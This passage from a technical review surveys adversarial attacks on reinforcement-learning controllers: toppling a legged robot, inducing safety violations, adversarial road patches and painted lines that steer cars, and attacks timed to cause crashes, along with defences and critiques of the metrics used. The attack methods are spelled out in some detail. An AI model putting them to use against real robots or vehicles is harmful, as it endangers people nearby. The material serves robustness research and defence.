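They compared the attack with random pushes on the simple controller, using forces on the body of up to 100 N per axis. Four standard tests, including constant pushes, short impacts and maximum pushes in random directions, caused no falls in 1,000 trials, but the learned attacker made the robot fall every time. However, the random pushes changed direction at most once every two seconds, while the attacker could adjust its force at every control step, so part of its advantage may come from reacting quickly.

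A contest with human attackers reduces that concern. Shi and colleagues gave 100 volunteers with a background in robotics five minutes each to topple the simulated robot, using joysticks to push it and change its commands. Three succeeded, and their robots stayed up for 4.0 to 11.5 seconds on average. A learned attacker needed 1.38 seconds, even though it was limited to five changes a second and, like the volunteers, had no access to the joint readings.

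### Falls on the real robot

No attacker succeeded against the Miki controller by changing only the commands, only the observations or only the forces, but changing any two of them was enough. A test that disturbs one thing at a time, as most observation attacks on simulated walkers do, could therefore have made this controller look safe.

Shi and colleagues could not reproduce the forces on hardware, so they attacked the real ANYmal through its commands and orientation estimate. With orientation errors of up to 3°, the robot lost its balance on flat ground both in simulation and in reality. When they scaled the same attack down to 2°, it stayed upright in both. This agreement is good evidence that the weakness is not an artefact of the simulator. However, 2° is not a proven safe limit, because they did not train a new attack for the smaller range.

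*Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), a survey, cites the study as proof that attackers can exploit particular phases of the robot's gait. The experiments do not establish this, because they did not compare attacks at different phases. They did show that the attacker can use the terrain. In simulation, the attacker turned the robot towards the edge of a staircase and then toppled it there.

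Shi and colleagues also toppled a simulated Unitree A1 robot whose controller plans its movements with a model of the robot's physics, so the weakness is not specific to neural networks.

Two later papers, *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning in Robotics via Adaptive Gradient-Masked Adversarial Attacks* (2025), evaluate observation attacks on ANYmal in a simulator and include uniform random noise among their baselines.

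### Retraining on the falls

To repair the Miki controller, Shi and colleagues continued its training in simulation and replaced the usual random disturbances with the learned attacker 5% of the time. They then trained new attackers against the retrained controller. None succeeded, in simulation or on the real robot, even with orientation errors of up to 5°. The robot also kept its footing on a wet whiteboard and a soft mattress, where it had quickly lost its balance with the original controller.

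The repair barely affected normal performance, raising the average error in following speed commands by at most 0.008 m/s across four kinds of terrain. By contrast, SA-PPO had halved HalfCheetah's undisturbed return in one set of experiments. The difference may be because the ANYmal controller had already learned to handle random disturbances and faced the attacker only occasionally.

The failed new attacks are weaker evidence than the successful first one. KataGo also beat the attackers it had trained on and then lost to new ones. Shi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simpler test. They trained a walker without sideways pushes, and an attacker toppled it by pushing it to the left. After retraining, the walker resisted those pushes, but a second attacker toppled it by pushing it to the right.

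### Counting safety separately from reward

A fall is an obvious failure. Many robots can also do their task well while breaking a rule, for instance by driving too fast. Safe reinforcement learning handles this by giving the agent two signals at each step, a reward $r_t$ and a safety cost $c_t$, which is positive when the agent breaks a rule. The agent has to solve

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le\kappa,$$

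where $\kappa$ is the cost it may incur on average.

*On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2022) shows why such agents are vulnerable to attack. A safety limit usually matters only because some policies would earn a higher return than the best safe policy by breaking it. Liu and colleagues call these policies "tempting". They are all unsafe, since a safe policy with a higher return would itself be the best safe policy. Liu and colleagues also proved, for a slightly enlarged set of policies, that the cost of the best safe policy equals the limit $\kappa$, so any attack that adds cost pushes it over.

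Two observation attacks follow from this. Max-cost uses the victim's estimate of future cost to find the observation within the budget that leads to the most costly action. Max-reward looks for the observation that leads to the most rewarding action. If it raises the return of an optimal safe agent, the agent must have become unsafe, and anyone who monitors only the return will see an improvement.

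A bound in the same paper suggests a defence. Altering a single observation can raise the expected cost by at most

$$2L\epsilon\Big(p_s\,C_m+\frac{\gamma\,C_m}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

$L$ measures how sharply the policy's action probabilities change with the observation, $C_m$ is the largest cost of one step, and $p_s$ is the highest probability of entering an unsafe state from the current one. A smoother policy has a smaller $L$ and so a lower bound. The bound is loose because at $\gamma=0.99$ the second term alone is 99 times $C_m$.

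### An attack learned from safe recordings

Max-cost and Max-reward need access to the victim's networks. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (Fan, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has only 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and a copy of the task to train in. The attacker never queries the victim and does not know its safety rules, but can read and alter the victim's observations during the attack.

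The recordings contain hardly any violations, so the attacker has to infer what the victim avoids. It trains its own agent on the task, then trains a scoring network $\hat c$ to output −1 for observations from the recordings and +1 for observations from its own agent. A high score marks situations that the victim tends to avoid. The attacker then trains its agent to avoid high scores and retrains the scoring network on the agent's new behaviour. It also uses the recordings to train a model $f$ that predicts the next observation from the current one and an action.

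During the attack, the attacker's own agent $\hat\pi$ stands in for the victim. At each step, 25 PGD steps look for the change $\delta$ that maximises

$$\hat c\big(f(o_t,\ \hat\pi(o_t+\delta))\big),\qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

As with the Q-values in Robust Sarsa, the model $f$ receives the true observation $o_t$.

Fan and colleagues tested the attack on simulated cars and drones and in the driving simulator MetaDrive. In the Circle tasks the agent must not cross a side boundary, in the Run tasks it must not leave a corridor or exceed a speed limit, and in MetaDrive it must stay below 10 km/h. Each step with a violation adds at most 1 to the episode's cost. Episodes last up to 300 steps, or 1,001 in MetaDrive, so dividing an episode's cost by the maximum number of steps gives a minimum for the share of steps with a violation.

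| Task | Budgets | Cost without attack | Cost at smallest budget | Cost at largest budget | Violating steps at largest budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarCircle | 0.05–0.20 | 1.14 | 80.60 | 124.80 | at least 41% |
| CarRun | 0.05–0.20 | 0.10 | 1.88 | 256.62 | at least 85% |
| DroneCircle | 0.01–0.05 | 0.16 | 27.18 | 54.82 | at least 18% |
| DroneRun | 0.05–0.20 | 0.00 | 8.68 | 256.14 | at least 85% |
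| MetaDrive | 0.003–0.007 | 0.01 | 7.73 | 11.93 | at least 1% |

The budgets apply to raw sensor values, so they have no common scale, and the table cannot rank the tasks by fragility.

The attack caused more cost than random noise in 12 of the 15 combinations of task and budget. In seven of them it also beat Max-cost and Max-reward, even though those attacks have access to the victim. Noise caused more cost on CarRun at a budget of 0.05 and on DroneRun at budgets of 0.05 and 0.10. On DroneRun at 0.10, the attack caused a cost of 65.6, while uniform noise caused 128.8 in a separate test. The cost rose to 267.1 when Fan and colleagues replaced the stand-in agent with the real victim's gradients, so the stand-in evidently approximated that victim poorly.

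The recordings can come from a different safe controller for the same task. The median cost was then 1.03 times as high as with recordings of the victim.

Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot on an indoor track. They altered the compressed camera image and the speed readings inside the robot's software, not the scene in front of the camera. The robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs. An attack that used the same stand-in agent but only maximised the change in action drove it off the track in 10 of 25 runs, and random noise did so in none of five.

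Training on attacked observations gave little protection. On CarCircle at 0.10, agents trained against Max-cost, Max-reward or noise still had costs of 65 to 72, compared with 96.8 for the undefended agent. On DroneRun their costs were 108 to 259, higher than the undefended agent's. The SA-PPO penalty, which makes the policy smoother, worked better. Its best version cut the cost to 0.8 on CarCircle and to zero on DroneRun. But Fan and colleagues report that such training lowered the clean return on DroneRun from 1,137 to 553.

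Keeping a distance from the limit also helped. Some CarRun agents trained with another method drove more slowly and had a clean return of 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the faster agent. They committed no violations at attack budgets up to 0.10, and at 0.20 their cost was 29 to 68, compared with 257.

### Noise and cost-seeking attacks on a team

*Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) compares attacks on teams of agents. In its main test, six agents jointly control two simulated robot hands that turn objects, and a violation occurs when one finger moves outside its permitted range. The attacker alters the observations of three agents, with a budget of 0.06. The paper's own attack, MinMax, chooses harmful actions for those three agents, assuming the other three will try to compensate, then searches for observations that cause these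 actions. The table shows the version of MinMax that maximises safety cost, used against victims trained with four methods. Each cell gives the reward, then the safety cost.

| Victim | No attack | Random noise | Maximal action difference | Max-cost | Max-reward | MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACPO | 526 / 66 | 497 / 129 | 507 / 98 | 528 / 123 | 551 / 118 | 538 / 130 |
| MAPPO-Lag | 619 / 0 | 597 / 0 | 615 / 0 | 624 / 19 | 641 / 9 | 627 / 21 |
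| WCMASAC | 633 / 7 | 610 / 8 | 626 / 16 | 630 / 21 | 652 / 16 | 635 / 26 |
| HASAC-Lag | 543 / 27 | 502 / 47 | 532 / 40 | 547 / 42 | 574 / 47 | 552 / 47 |

Attacks that seek cost clearly work better than random noise against MAPPO-Lag and WCMASAC, where noise causes few or no extra violations. Against MACPO and HASAC-Lag, random noise causes more violations than Max-cost and about as many as MinMax. Those two victims already broke the rule often without an attack, so almost any disturbance may make them break it more. Zhu and colleagues also report standard deviations of around 40 for most MACPO costs, far more than the gap between noise and the best attack.

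### What the return hides

If the attacks were judged by reward alone, random noise would seem the most damaging to all four teams, even though it caused no violations in the MAPPO-Lag team. Max-cost would seem harmless because it left every team's reward within 1% of its value without an attack, and max-reward would seem to improve performance.

Ranking attack budgets by the drop in return can even put them in the wrong order. On DroneRun, Fan and colleagues' attack cut the return by 27% at the smallest budget and by 15% at the largest, while the safety cost rose from 8.68 to 256.14. In MetaDrive, the return fell by at most 4%, even though the car began speeding.

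Total safety cost can also understate the harm of an attack, because a robot that crashes early has less time to break rules. On DroneCircle, raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.20 increased the share of violating steps from 9% to 26%. It also increased the share of episodes that ended early from 4% to 94%, which reduced the total cost at the larger budgets. For the wheeled robot, Fan and colleagues therefore counted all steps remaining after it left the track as violations.

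## Attacks on camera-based driving agents

The attack that drove the wheeled robot off its track changed the camera image inside the robot's software. Someone standing beside a road can only change what the camera films, for instance by painting the tarmac or putting up a sign. *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning* (Wong, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who prints a patch, fixes it to a road, sign or building, and cannot alter it afterwards. The attacker also cannot tamper with the car's GPS or its lidar, which measures distances with a laser. The patch can be conspicuous because nobody in the car is watching the road.

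Unlike an FGSM perturbation in Atari, a printed pattern covers only part of the image, but it can use any printable colour. As the car approaches, the pattern's size, shape and position in the image change with distance and viewing angle, so the attacker has to find a single pattern that works from many viewpoints. The precomputed masks for Pong and Freeway also reused one pattern, but they always covered the same pixels.

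Demontis, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, survey 86 studies and ask which attacks and defences apply to cars. They list 13 papers that tested attacks on driving tasks. Only three used attacks that change the scene itself, two by painting a pattern on the road and one by adding an object. Most of the others altered sensor readings, training rewards or the information that vehicles exchange. Demontis and colleagues add that hardly anyone has tested these attacks on real cars, probably because of the cost, and that most studies leave out weather, lighting and sensor noise.

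### A pattern that steers the car to a chosen place

*Targeted Attack on Deep RL-based Autonomous Driving with Learned Visual Patterns* (Buddareddygari, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents an attack meant to make a car end up in a particular place, such as off the road to the right. The attacker fixes a patterned rectangle to the ground beside the track in CarRacing-v0, a simple racing game. The victim is an actor-critic agent trained for 100,000 episodes. It sees the last four greyscale images of the track from above and controls steering, acceleration and braking. The attacker has white-box access to the agent.

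To optimise the pattern, the attacker has to know how it will look in each image. The attacker knows how the car responds to its controls, so it can work out the car's position at each step and from that the position of the rectangle in the image. A geometric transformation then warps the pattern into the right shape. Call the warped pattern $P_t$, and let the mask $M_t$ be 1 inside the rectangle and 0 elsewhere. The victim sees

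$$x'_t=x_t\odot(1-M_t)+P_t\odot M_t,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the images pixel by pixel. This replaces whatever was inside the rectangle and leaves the rest of the image alone.

The attacker also needs to predict where the victim's reaction will take the car. The simulator provides no gradients, so Buddareddygari and colleagues trained a model $f$ to predict the next image from the current one and an action. One network compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a second, recurrent network predicts how that list will change. They collected the training data by running the victim with random noise added to its actions. Without the noise, the car would seldom have left the road, and the model would have had little data on the places where the attacker wanted the car to go.

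The attacker then picks a target image $x_{\text{target}}$ that shows the car in the chosen place and looks for the pattern that minimises

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big\lVert f\big(x_t,\pi(x'_t)\big)-x_{\text{target}}\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

The victim's policy $\pi$ receives the image with the pattern, while $f$ receives the image without it, because the pattern does not directly change how the car moves. The sum includes every step, so a pattern scores better if it brings the car to the target early. The gradient passes back through $f$, the policy and the warping to the pattern. Buddareddygari and colleagues repeated a 25-step drive 1,000 times and adjusted the pattern after each drive.

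The pattern measures 25 by 30 pixels, about 8% of a standard 96 × 96 CarRacing image. It replaces the pixels underneath, so the budget $\epsilon$ of 0.9 limits the pattern's own brightness. This budget allows almost any shade of grey and is hardly comparable to an Atari budget of 0.001 for every pixel.

Buddareddygari and colleagues tested the attack on a straight road, a left bend and a right bend, and compared it with ten rectangles of random greys. They measured the change in return over the 25 steps and the action error, which is the mean squared difference between the victim's actions with and without the object.

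| Road | Action error, random pattern | Change in return, random pattern | Action error, learned pattern | Change in return, learned pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 0.064 | 0% | 0.126 | −17.7% |
| Left bend | 0.069 | 0% | 0.138 | −32.3% |
| Right bend | 0.046 | −10.7% | 0.062 | −32.2% |

The learned pattern pulled the car away from its normal path on all three roads. It brought the car roughly to the target position, but not to the target heading. On the straight road, the target image showed the car completely off the road, but the attack took it only partly off.

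The action error is a poor measure of the harm. A random pattern on the straight road caused an error of 0.064 and did not reduce the victim's return, while the learned pattern on the right bend caused an error of 0.062 and reduced the return by 32%. The change in return is also an imperfect measure, because 25 steps are too few to show whether the car would have recovered. The experiment covered only three roads, so it shows that such patterns can work, but not how often.

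Buddareddygari and colleagues tested robustness to placement by moving the finished pattern around beside the straight road without optimising it again. The pattern worked at least as well closer to the track, but less well further away, where part of it fell outside the image. Optimising over 30 steps rather than 25 left the car slightly further from the target, because the pattern was out of view by then.

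Contrast also mattered. When $\epsilon$ was 0.1, which leaves the rectangle nearly black, the action error on the straight road was 0.064, the same as for a random pattern with full contrast. The placement test provides little evidence about real roadside signs, because a view from above lacks the perspective that makes a sign look larger as a car approaches it.

### Painted lines in CARLA

In *Simple Physical Adversarial Examples against End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models*, Boloor, He and colleagues (2019) attacked models that drive using a forward-facing camera by painting black lines on roads in the CARLA simulator. They wanted an attack that changes the physical surroundings, is simple to carry out, looks unsuspicious and has a physical effect such as a crash. Black lines resemble tyre marks, and few human drivers would react to them.

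Boloor and colleagues used a version of CARLA that came with two camera-based drivers. One was trained by reinforcement learning with A3C, the other by imitation learning, in which a network learns to copy recorded human driving. The researchers tested lines at different positions and angles, singly or in parallel pairs, by running the simulator each time, without using gradients.

Some of the lines sent both drivers out of their lane, but the attacks succeeded more often against the A3C driver, which had also performed worse than the imitation driver on unfamiliar streets without any attack. Boloor and colleagues chose test roads on which the drivers made few mistakes, but the A3C driver may still have had less margin for error. The difference in attack success is therefore weak evidence that reinforcement learning itself makes a driver easier to fool.

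The researchers studied the imitation driver in more detail because it drove better than the reinforcement learning driver. Demontis and colleagues list the painted-line attack among attacks on reinforcement learning, but its best-known results are for the imitation driver, so they don't belong in a comparison with Atari agents or walking robots.

The extended study, *Attacking Vision-based Perception in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Models* (Boloor, Garimella and colleagues, 2019), replaced the exhaustive search with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose a promising pattern to try next. The most successful search maximised the total absolute difference between the steering angles with and without the lines. On right bends, 95% of 600 simulated drives ended in a collision. On straight roads 7.5% did, and on left bends none did, although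 the car entered the opposite lane in almost every left-bend drive. These percentages are for patterns the search selected, so they don't measure how likely any particular line is to cause a crash.

Summing the steering angles without taking their absolute values worked much less well. On straight roads, only 1% of the drives in that search were unsafe. The imitation driver often swerved and then steered back, so the positive and negative angles cancelled out even when the car had left its lane.

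The researchers also traced which parts of the image most strongly activated the imitation network. On a right bend without the black lines, the network responded mainly to the curve of the double yellow line. With the black lines on the road, it responded mainly to them, much as it responded to the kerb on a left bend, and steered left instead of right. Like the fake ball in Pong, the lines probably worked because they resembled something the agent had learned to react to.

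*Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks* (Mohan, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on an Audi Q8 at three crossings. The models, all trained to imitate recorded driving, received 97 numbers describing the car, its lane and up to ten nearby road users, and predicted the car's path 20 steps ahead. PGD with a budget of 0.05 shifted the predicted end point by up to about 8 metres. The attack could change every number, including the flags that mark whether a nearby object exists, which it could set to values such as 0.95 that no real sensor would report. The predictions never reached the steering or the brakes, so the test could measure prediction errors but not a collision rate.

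### When other parts of the car overrule the network

Fooling a driving agent's neural network does not always send the car off course. Wong and colleagues attacked three complete driving agents, NEAT, TCP and Rails, which other researchers had entered in the CARLA Leaderboard, a public competition. NEAT and TCP learned by imitating an expert driver, while Rails learned from action values computed on recorded drives, a form of reinforcement learning without new trial and error.

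To make a patch, Wong and colleagues first drove the agent through the chosen place several times and saved the camera images. They then inserted a candidate patch into every image as it would look from that position. They blurred it to match the camera's resolution and varied its colours, because simulated daylight bleaches them. The optimisation looks for one patch $p$ that works across all the images:

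$$\min_p\ \sum_x A\big(M(x+p)\big)+\text{penalties}$$

$M$ is the agent's network and $x+p$ is an image with the patch inserted. $A$ measures how far the network's output is from what the attacker wants, and the penalties discourage, for example, colours that a printer cannot reproduce. Some networks output a list of waypoints, which are positions the car should drive through, measured from the car itself at $(0,0)$. To stop such a car, the attacker uses

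$$A=\sum_i\lVert(x_i,y_i)\rVert^2,$$

which is smallest when every waypoint lies at the car's current position, so that the car has nowhere to go.

Wong and colleagues then placed the finished patches in CARLA and ran the agents with their original code. The stopping attack often worked on different agents. Steering a car out of its lane was harder, because other parts of the agent process the network's output before it controls the car. A standard feedback controller turns the network's waypoints into steering and throttle commands, and NEAT and TCP also check the waypoints against the GPS route. If the waypoints point too far from the next GPS target, these two agents ignore them and steer towards the target.

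The GPS check probably explains part of the difference between the stopping and steering attacks. It corrects the car's direction of travel but does not counter a command to stop. Because of this check, testing an attack on the network alone can overstate the danger to the car. The Atari and MuJoCo agents had no such safeguard, since their networks' actions went straight to the environment.

### Collision rates for drivers trained by reinforcement learning

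Some of the clearest collision rates come from drivers without cameras. In *Less is More*, Fan, Lei and colleagues (2024) trained four drivers in the traffic simulator SUMO to turn left across traffic at a junction without signals. Each driver receives its own speed and direction, plus the distance, bearing, speed and direction of the six nearest vehicles. It controls only its acceleration, so it cannot leave its lane. Each driver uses a different algorithm: PPO, SAC, TD3 (an improved version of DDPG) or FNI-RL (a method designed for safe driving).

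The attacker, trained with PPO, chooses at each step whether to attack and which acceleration to induce in the victim. FGSM or PGD then searches for a change to the observation that produces this acceleration. Fan and colleagues call the attack black-box, but FGSM and PGD need gradients, so the attacker must have access to the victim's network or a substitute for it.

The table shows the results with PGD over 100 drives. Each cell gives the share of drives that ended in a collision, then the average return. In the "random target" attack, the attacker picks the desired acceleration at random at every step. The "few steps" attack altered the observation two to three times per drive on average.

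| Victim | No attack | Random target | Learned target, every step | Learned target, few steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 10% / 25.7 | 39% / 19.9 | 95% / 15.8 | 96% / 15.2 |
| SAC | 0% / 27.3 | 39% / 19.1 | 79% / 19.8 | 98% / 14.4 |
| TD3 | 20% / 25.6 | 73% / 17.6 | 99% / 15.1 | 90% / 16.8 |
| FNI-RL | 2% / 26.1 | 38% / 18.5 | 97% / 14.6 | 89% / 15.0 |

The safe-driving method gave little protection. A well-chosen target matters a great deal, but the random-target attack still uses PGD, so it is not a random-noise baseline. Fan and colleagues also let an attacker replace the victim's acceleration, which caused collisions in 94% to 100% of drives. Changing the observation was nearly as effective.

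The few-steps attack caused collisions in 88% to 98% of drives in dense traffic and 64% to 84% in light traffic, where a wrong acceleration does less harm because there are fewer cars to hit. Within each range, the rate depended on the victim and on whether the attack used FGSM or PGD. Collision rates without an attack also varied, and the PPO driver crashed in 32% of undisturbed drives in light traffic, so a collision rate under attack is hard to interpret without the attack-free rate for the same traffic.

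### Why crashes and return can disagree

For the SAC driver, attacking every step with a learned target caused twice as many collisions as the random-target attack, yet the average return was slightly higher. The reward explains this. At each step the driver earns

$$r_t=\frac{v_t}{v_{\max}}-c_t,$$

where $v_t$ is its speed and $c_t$ is 1 if it collides and 0 otherwise. A collision therefore costs only as much as the car earns in one step at full speed. Most of the lost return comes from the steps that the car no longer drives, so it depends on when the crash happens. In a 30-step drive, a car that goes at full speed and crashes on the last step earns 29 points, while one that completes the drive safely at half speed earns 15.

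Random targets slowed the SAC driver from 13.2 to 11.0 metres per second, which reduced its return even when it didn't crash. The learned targets kept it at 13.4 until the collision. Under the few-steps attack, 98% of its drives ended in a crash, but its return fell by only 47% on a normalised scale whose floor is zero, the return of a car that never moves.

Fan and colleagues rewarded their attacker only when the victim collided. SA-RL rewards the attacker for lowering the victim's return, but an attacker trained that way might learn to make the car crawl instead of crash. Shi and colleagues stopped using this kind of reward on ANYmal for a similar reason.

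Other driving measures can give different results from return and from each other. A patch that stops a car reduces route completion, the share of the planned route that the car covers, without causing a collision or a lane departure. A car that drifts into an empty opposite lane commits a lane violation but may still complete its route and collect nearly its full reward. On Boloor and colleagues' left bends, the car was in the opposite lane in 99.8% of drives but never collided. The TD3 driver failed to complete 28% of its undisturbed turns but collided in only 20%, so some of its failures did not involve a crash.

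Newer defences train against attackers that seek collisions. *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) tests a driver trained this way at attack budgets of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05 in two traffic densities, and reports better resistance to learned, gradient-based and random changes. Wei, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense*, use nearly the same observations and reward as *Less is More*. Their attacker can act only a limited number of times per drive, so attacked steps are rare in the training data. They store these steps separately so that the driver learns from them, and limit how much the driver's action probabilities change when its observation is altered.

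Wei and colleagues report that their driving agent collided in 3.67% of drives under attack, 46.1% less often than the baseline, which implies a baseline rate of about 6.8%. The new method therefore prevented about three collisions in every 100 drives. Both rates are far below the 89% to 98% in *Less is More*, but the driving agents and attackers were different, so that difference does not show how much the defence helped.

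## Attacking at only a few moments: Atari, robot control and racing compared

The few-steps attack in *Less is More* made most driving agents crash by altering two or three observations per drive. An attack this infrequent is harder to detect, and it shows how much a task depends on single decisions. In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) attacked Atari agents at only a few moments, whereas Huang and colleagues had attacked them at every frame.

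### Striking when the victim has a strong preference

In an episode of $L$ steps, the attacker can choose among $2^L$ schedules of attacked and unattacked steps. Let $b_t$ be 1 if the attacker adds a change $\delta_t$ to the observation at step $t$, and 0 if not. The attacker wants the schedule and the changes that solve

$$\min_{b,\,\delta}\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad x'_t=x_t+b_t\delta_t,\qquad \sum_t b_t\le\Gamma,$$

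where $\Gamma$ is the largest number of attacks allowed. Nobody can check every schedule in a long game, because each attack changes all the later observations. Lin and colleagues therefore use a simple rule, which they call the strategically timed attack. It measures how strongly the victim prefers its favourite action to its least favourite one,

$$c(x_t)=\max_a \pi(a\mid x_t)-\min_a \pi(a\mid x_t),$$

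and strikes whenever this gap reaches a threshold $\beta$. In Pong, the gap is small while the ball is far away and large when it is about to reach the paddle.

For DQN, the attacker applies a softmax to the Q-values, as Huang and colleagues did, so the effect of a given threshold depends on the scale of the Q-values. With two actions, a Q-value difference of 0.5 gives a gap of 0.24 between the action probabilities, and a difference of 5 gives a gap of 0.99.

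When the rule selects a step, the attacker tries to make the victim take its least preferred action. Lin and colleagues use Carlini and Wagner's method for attacking image classifiers, which searches for a small change that produces a chosen wrong output. They stop the search once the largest pixel change is below 0.007, which is just under two grey levels.

Lin and colleagues attacked A3C and DQN agents in Ms. Pacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and Chopper Command. On average, attacking 25% of the steps reduced the return as much as attacking all of them. DQN lost more return than A3C in every game except Pong, so they suggest that better players may be more robust. Two algorithms in five games are weak evidence for that, and Qu and colleagues' results in Space Invaders suggest the opposite.

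The 25% figure also doesn't show how much the timing rule contributes, because Lin and colleagues did not compare it with attacking a random quarter of the steps. Kos and Song had found that altering every tenth frame did little harm, but they attacked different agents with a different budget.

Confidence can also be measured in other ways, such as the variance of the Q-values. Qu and colleagues used the entropy of the action probabilities, divided by its maximum for $m$ actions:

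$$\zeta_t=-\frac{1}{\log m}\sum_a \pi(a\mid x_t)\log\pi(a\mid x_t)$$

The attacker uses a measure of the victim's uncertainty that is 1 when all actions are equally likely and close to 0 when the victim is almost certain which action to take. It attacks when the measure is low. In Pong, low values also occur when the ball is near the paddle.

### Luring the victim to a chosen state

Lin and colleagues proposed a second attack, the enchanting attack, which tries to bring the victim to a particular state $H$ steps later. The attacker has to plan a sequence of actions that leads there and then make the victim take them.

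To plan, the attacker trains a network on recorded play to predict future frames from the current state and a list of actions. The attacker then samples 2,000 action sequences and ranks them by how close the predicted final image is to the target image. It keeps the best 400, draws new sequences that resemble them, and repeats. It then alters the current image so that the victim takes the first planned action. After the game moves on, the attacker makes a new plan from the state the victim has actually reached, so the attack can still succeed after one failed attempt.

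For targets fewer than 40 steps ahead, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where several enemies move at random and the network predicts the future less accurately.

Lin and colleagues created each target by saving the game, taking random actions for $H$ steps and recording where the agent ended up, so the targets were reachable but not especially dangerous. They also don't report how often an unattacked victim would have come close enough to the target to count as a success, which could happen fairly often over a few steps. The patterned rectangle beside the racetrack, by contrast, was designed to bring about a harmful state.

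### Predicting which wrong action would do harm

An attacker can use a strong preference for one action as a sign that the current choice matters to the victim, but not to predict what would happen after a wrong one. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict those consequences directly.

Their critical point attack uses a network that predicts the next state from the current state and action. At each step, the attacker first predicts where the victim will be $M$ steps later if nobody interferes. It then considers forcing the victim's next $N$ actions, lets the victim's own policy choose the rest, and predicts the state after $M$ steps again. A function $T$, which the attacker defines by hand for each task, measures how dangerous a state is. The attacker strikes if some forced sequence changes the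 predicted danger by more than a threshold $\Delta$:

$$\big|T(s'_{t+M})-T(s_{t+M})\big|>\Delta$$

Here $s'$ is the predicted state with the forced actions and $s$ is the one without them. If no sequence passes the threshold, the attacker waits and repeats the calculation at the next step.

In TORCS, $T$ is the car's distance from the centre of the track. Sun and colleagues force a single steering action ($N=1$) and look three steps ahead ($M=3$), because a wrong turn takes a moment to show its effect. At each step they try 200 steering angles. On a sample drive, their predictions of dangerous moments matched what happened in the simulator 81.5% of the time.

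Because the formula uses an absolute value, a forced action could pass the threshold by making the car safer, for instance by bringing it back from the edge to the centre. This should rarely matter for a competent driver, which is usually near the centre already.

In Pong and Breakout, $T$ is the distance between the paddle and the ball, multiplied by the probability that the ball is heading for the agent's side. The attacker predicts the contents of the console's memory rather than images, because an image does not directly give the ball's position. The attacker therefore needs to read the game's internal state as well as alter the image. Training and testing the prediction network took about 25 million frames.

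The threshold $\Delta$ has to suit the game. A low value lets the attacker use up its strike on a minor deviation, while a high one may keep it from striking at all. In TORCS, the attack worked best with $\Delta$ at about 0.82.

### Learning when to strike

The antagonist attack uses a second network that learns when to strike, so it needs no hand-written measure of danger. At each step, this network reads the state and outputs a number $p_t$ and an action $a'_t$. If $p_t$ is above 0.5 and the attacker has strikes left, the attacker alters the observation to make the victim take $a'_t$. Sun and colleagues trained the network with reinforcement learning, using the victim's reward with the sign reversed. They trained separate attackers with limits of one to five strikes.

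SA-RL and PA-AD use the same reversed reward but attack at every step, so they never have to learn when to act.

Besides Pong and Breakout, Sun and colleagues tested the antagonist on Hopper, HalfCheetah, Walker2d and InvertedPendulum, in which a cart must keep a pole upright. The table shows how many attacked steps each method needed to cause a large loss of return. A dash means they report no result.

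| Environment | Timed attack | Critical point attack | Antagonist attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 of 400 | 1 | – |
| InvertedPendulum | – | – | 2 |
| Hopper | – | – | 1 |
| HalfCheetah | – | – | 5 |
| Walker2d | – | – | 3 |

The timed attack has no results for the robots because it cannot handle continuous actions. It relies on identifying the policy's least preferred action, but a policy that outputs torques does not rank a list of actions.

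In Pong and Breakout, two wrong moves were enough to stop the paddle from reaching the ball, but one was not. The antagonist needed three, which Sun and colleagues attribute to its having to learn the strategy without prior knowledge of the game. Since it did not find the best attack in these games, it may not have found it on the robots either, so the robot counts are best read as upper limits. HalfCheetah, for example, might fail after fewer than five well-chosen wrong actions.

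The antagonist also needs less computation than the critical point attack to decide whether to strike. It makes only one pass through a trained network, whereas the critical point attack has to run its prediction network for every candidate sequence. Schott and colleagues note that the timed attack needs less computation than both, because it uses the victim's output and requires no training.

### What the counts measure

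Sun and colleagues also use Carlini and Wagner's method to force an action. They state that it succeeds every time, and they report no budget for the changes it makes. If the attacker can always force the action it wants, the number of steps it must attack depends on how much harm a wrong action does in that environment and how well the attacker chooses when to attack, not on how easily the victim's network can be fooled. A Hopper agent that resisted every change below 0.075 would still fall after one wrong action if the attacker could use a larger change.

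It is also unclear how the method works on the robots and the continuous-steering car, because Sun and colleagues describe it for a network that outputs a probability for each action, but not for one that outputs torques or a steering angle.

The Atari step counts probably refer to a single ball or point. Sun and colleagues write that the antagonist needs three steps in one "life cycle". They also report that the timed attack's 6 steps in Pong are 9.0% of the total and its 5 steps in Breakout are 4.5%, which implies episodes of about 67 and 111 steps. A Pong match to 21 points lasts far longer. An attacker would need many more strikes to make the agent lose the whole match, whereas a single strike in TORCS can end the race.

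These percentages are much lower than the 25% that Lin and colleagues reported. In their introduction, Sun and colleagues compare their own one or two steps with that 25%, but the direct comparison in the table is fairer. In the two Atari games, predicting the consequences of an attack reduced the number of attacked steps by a factor of about three.

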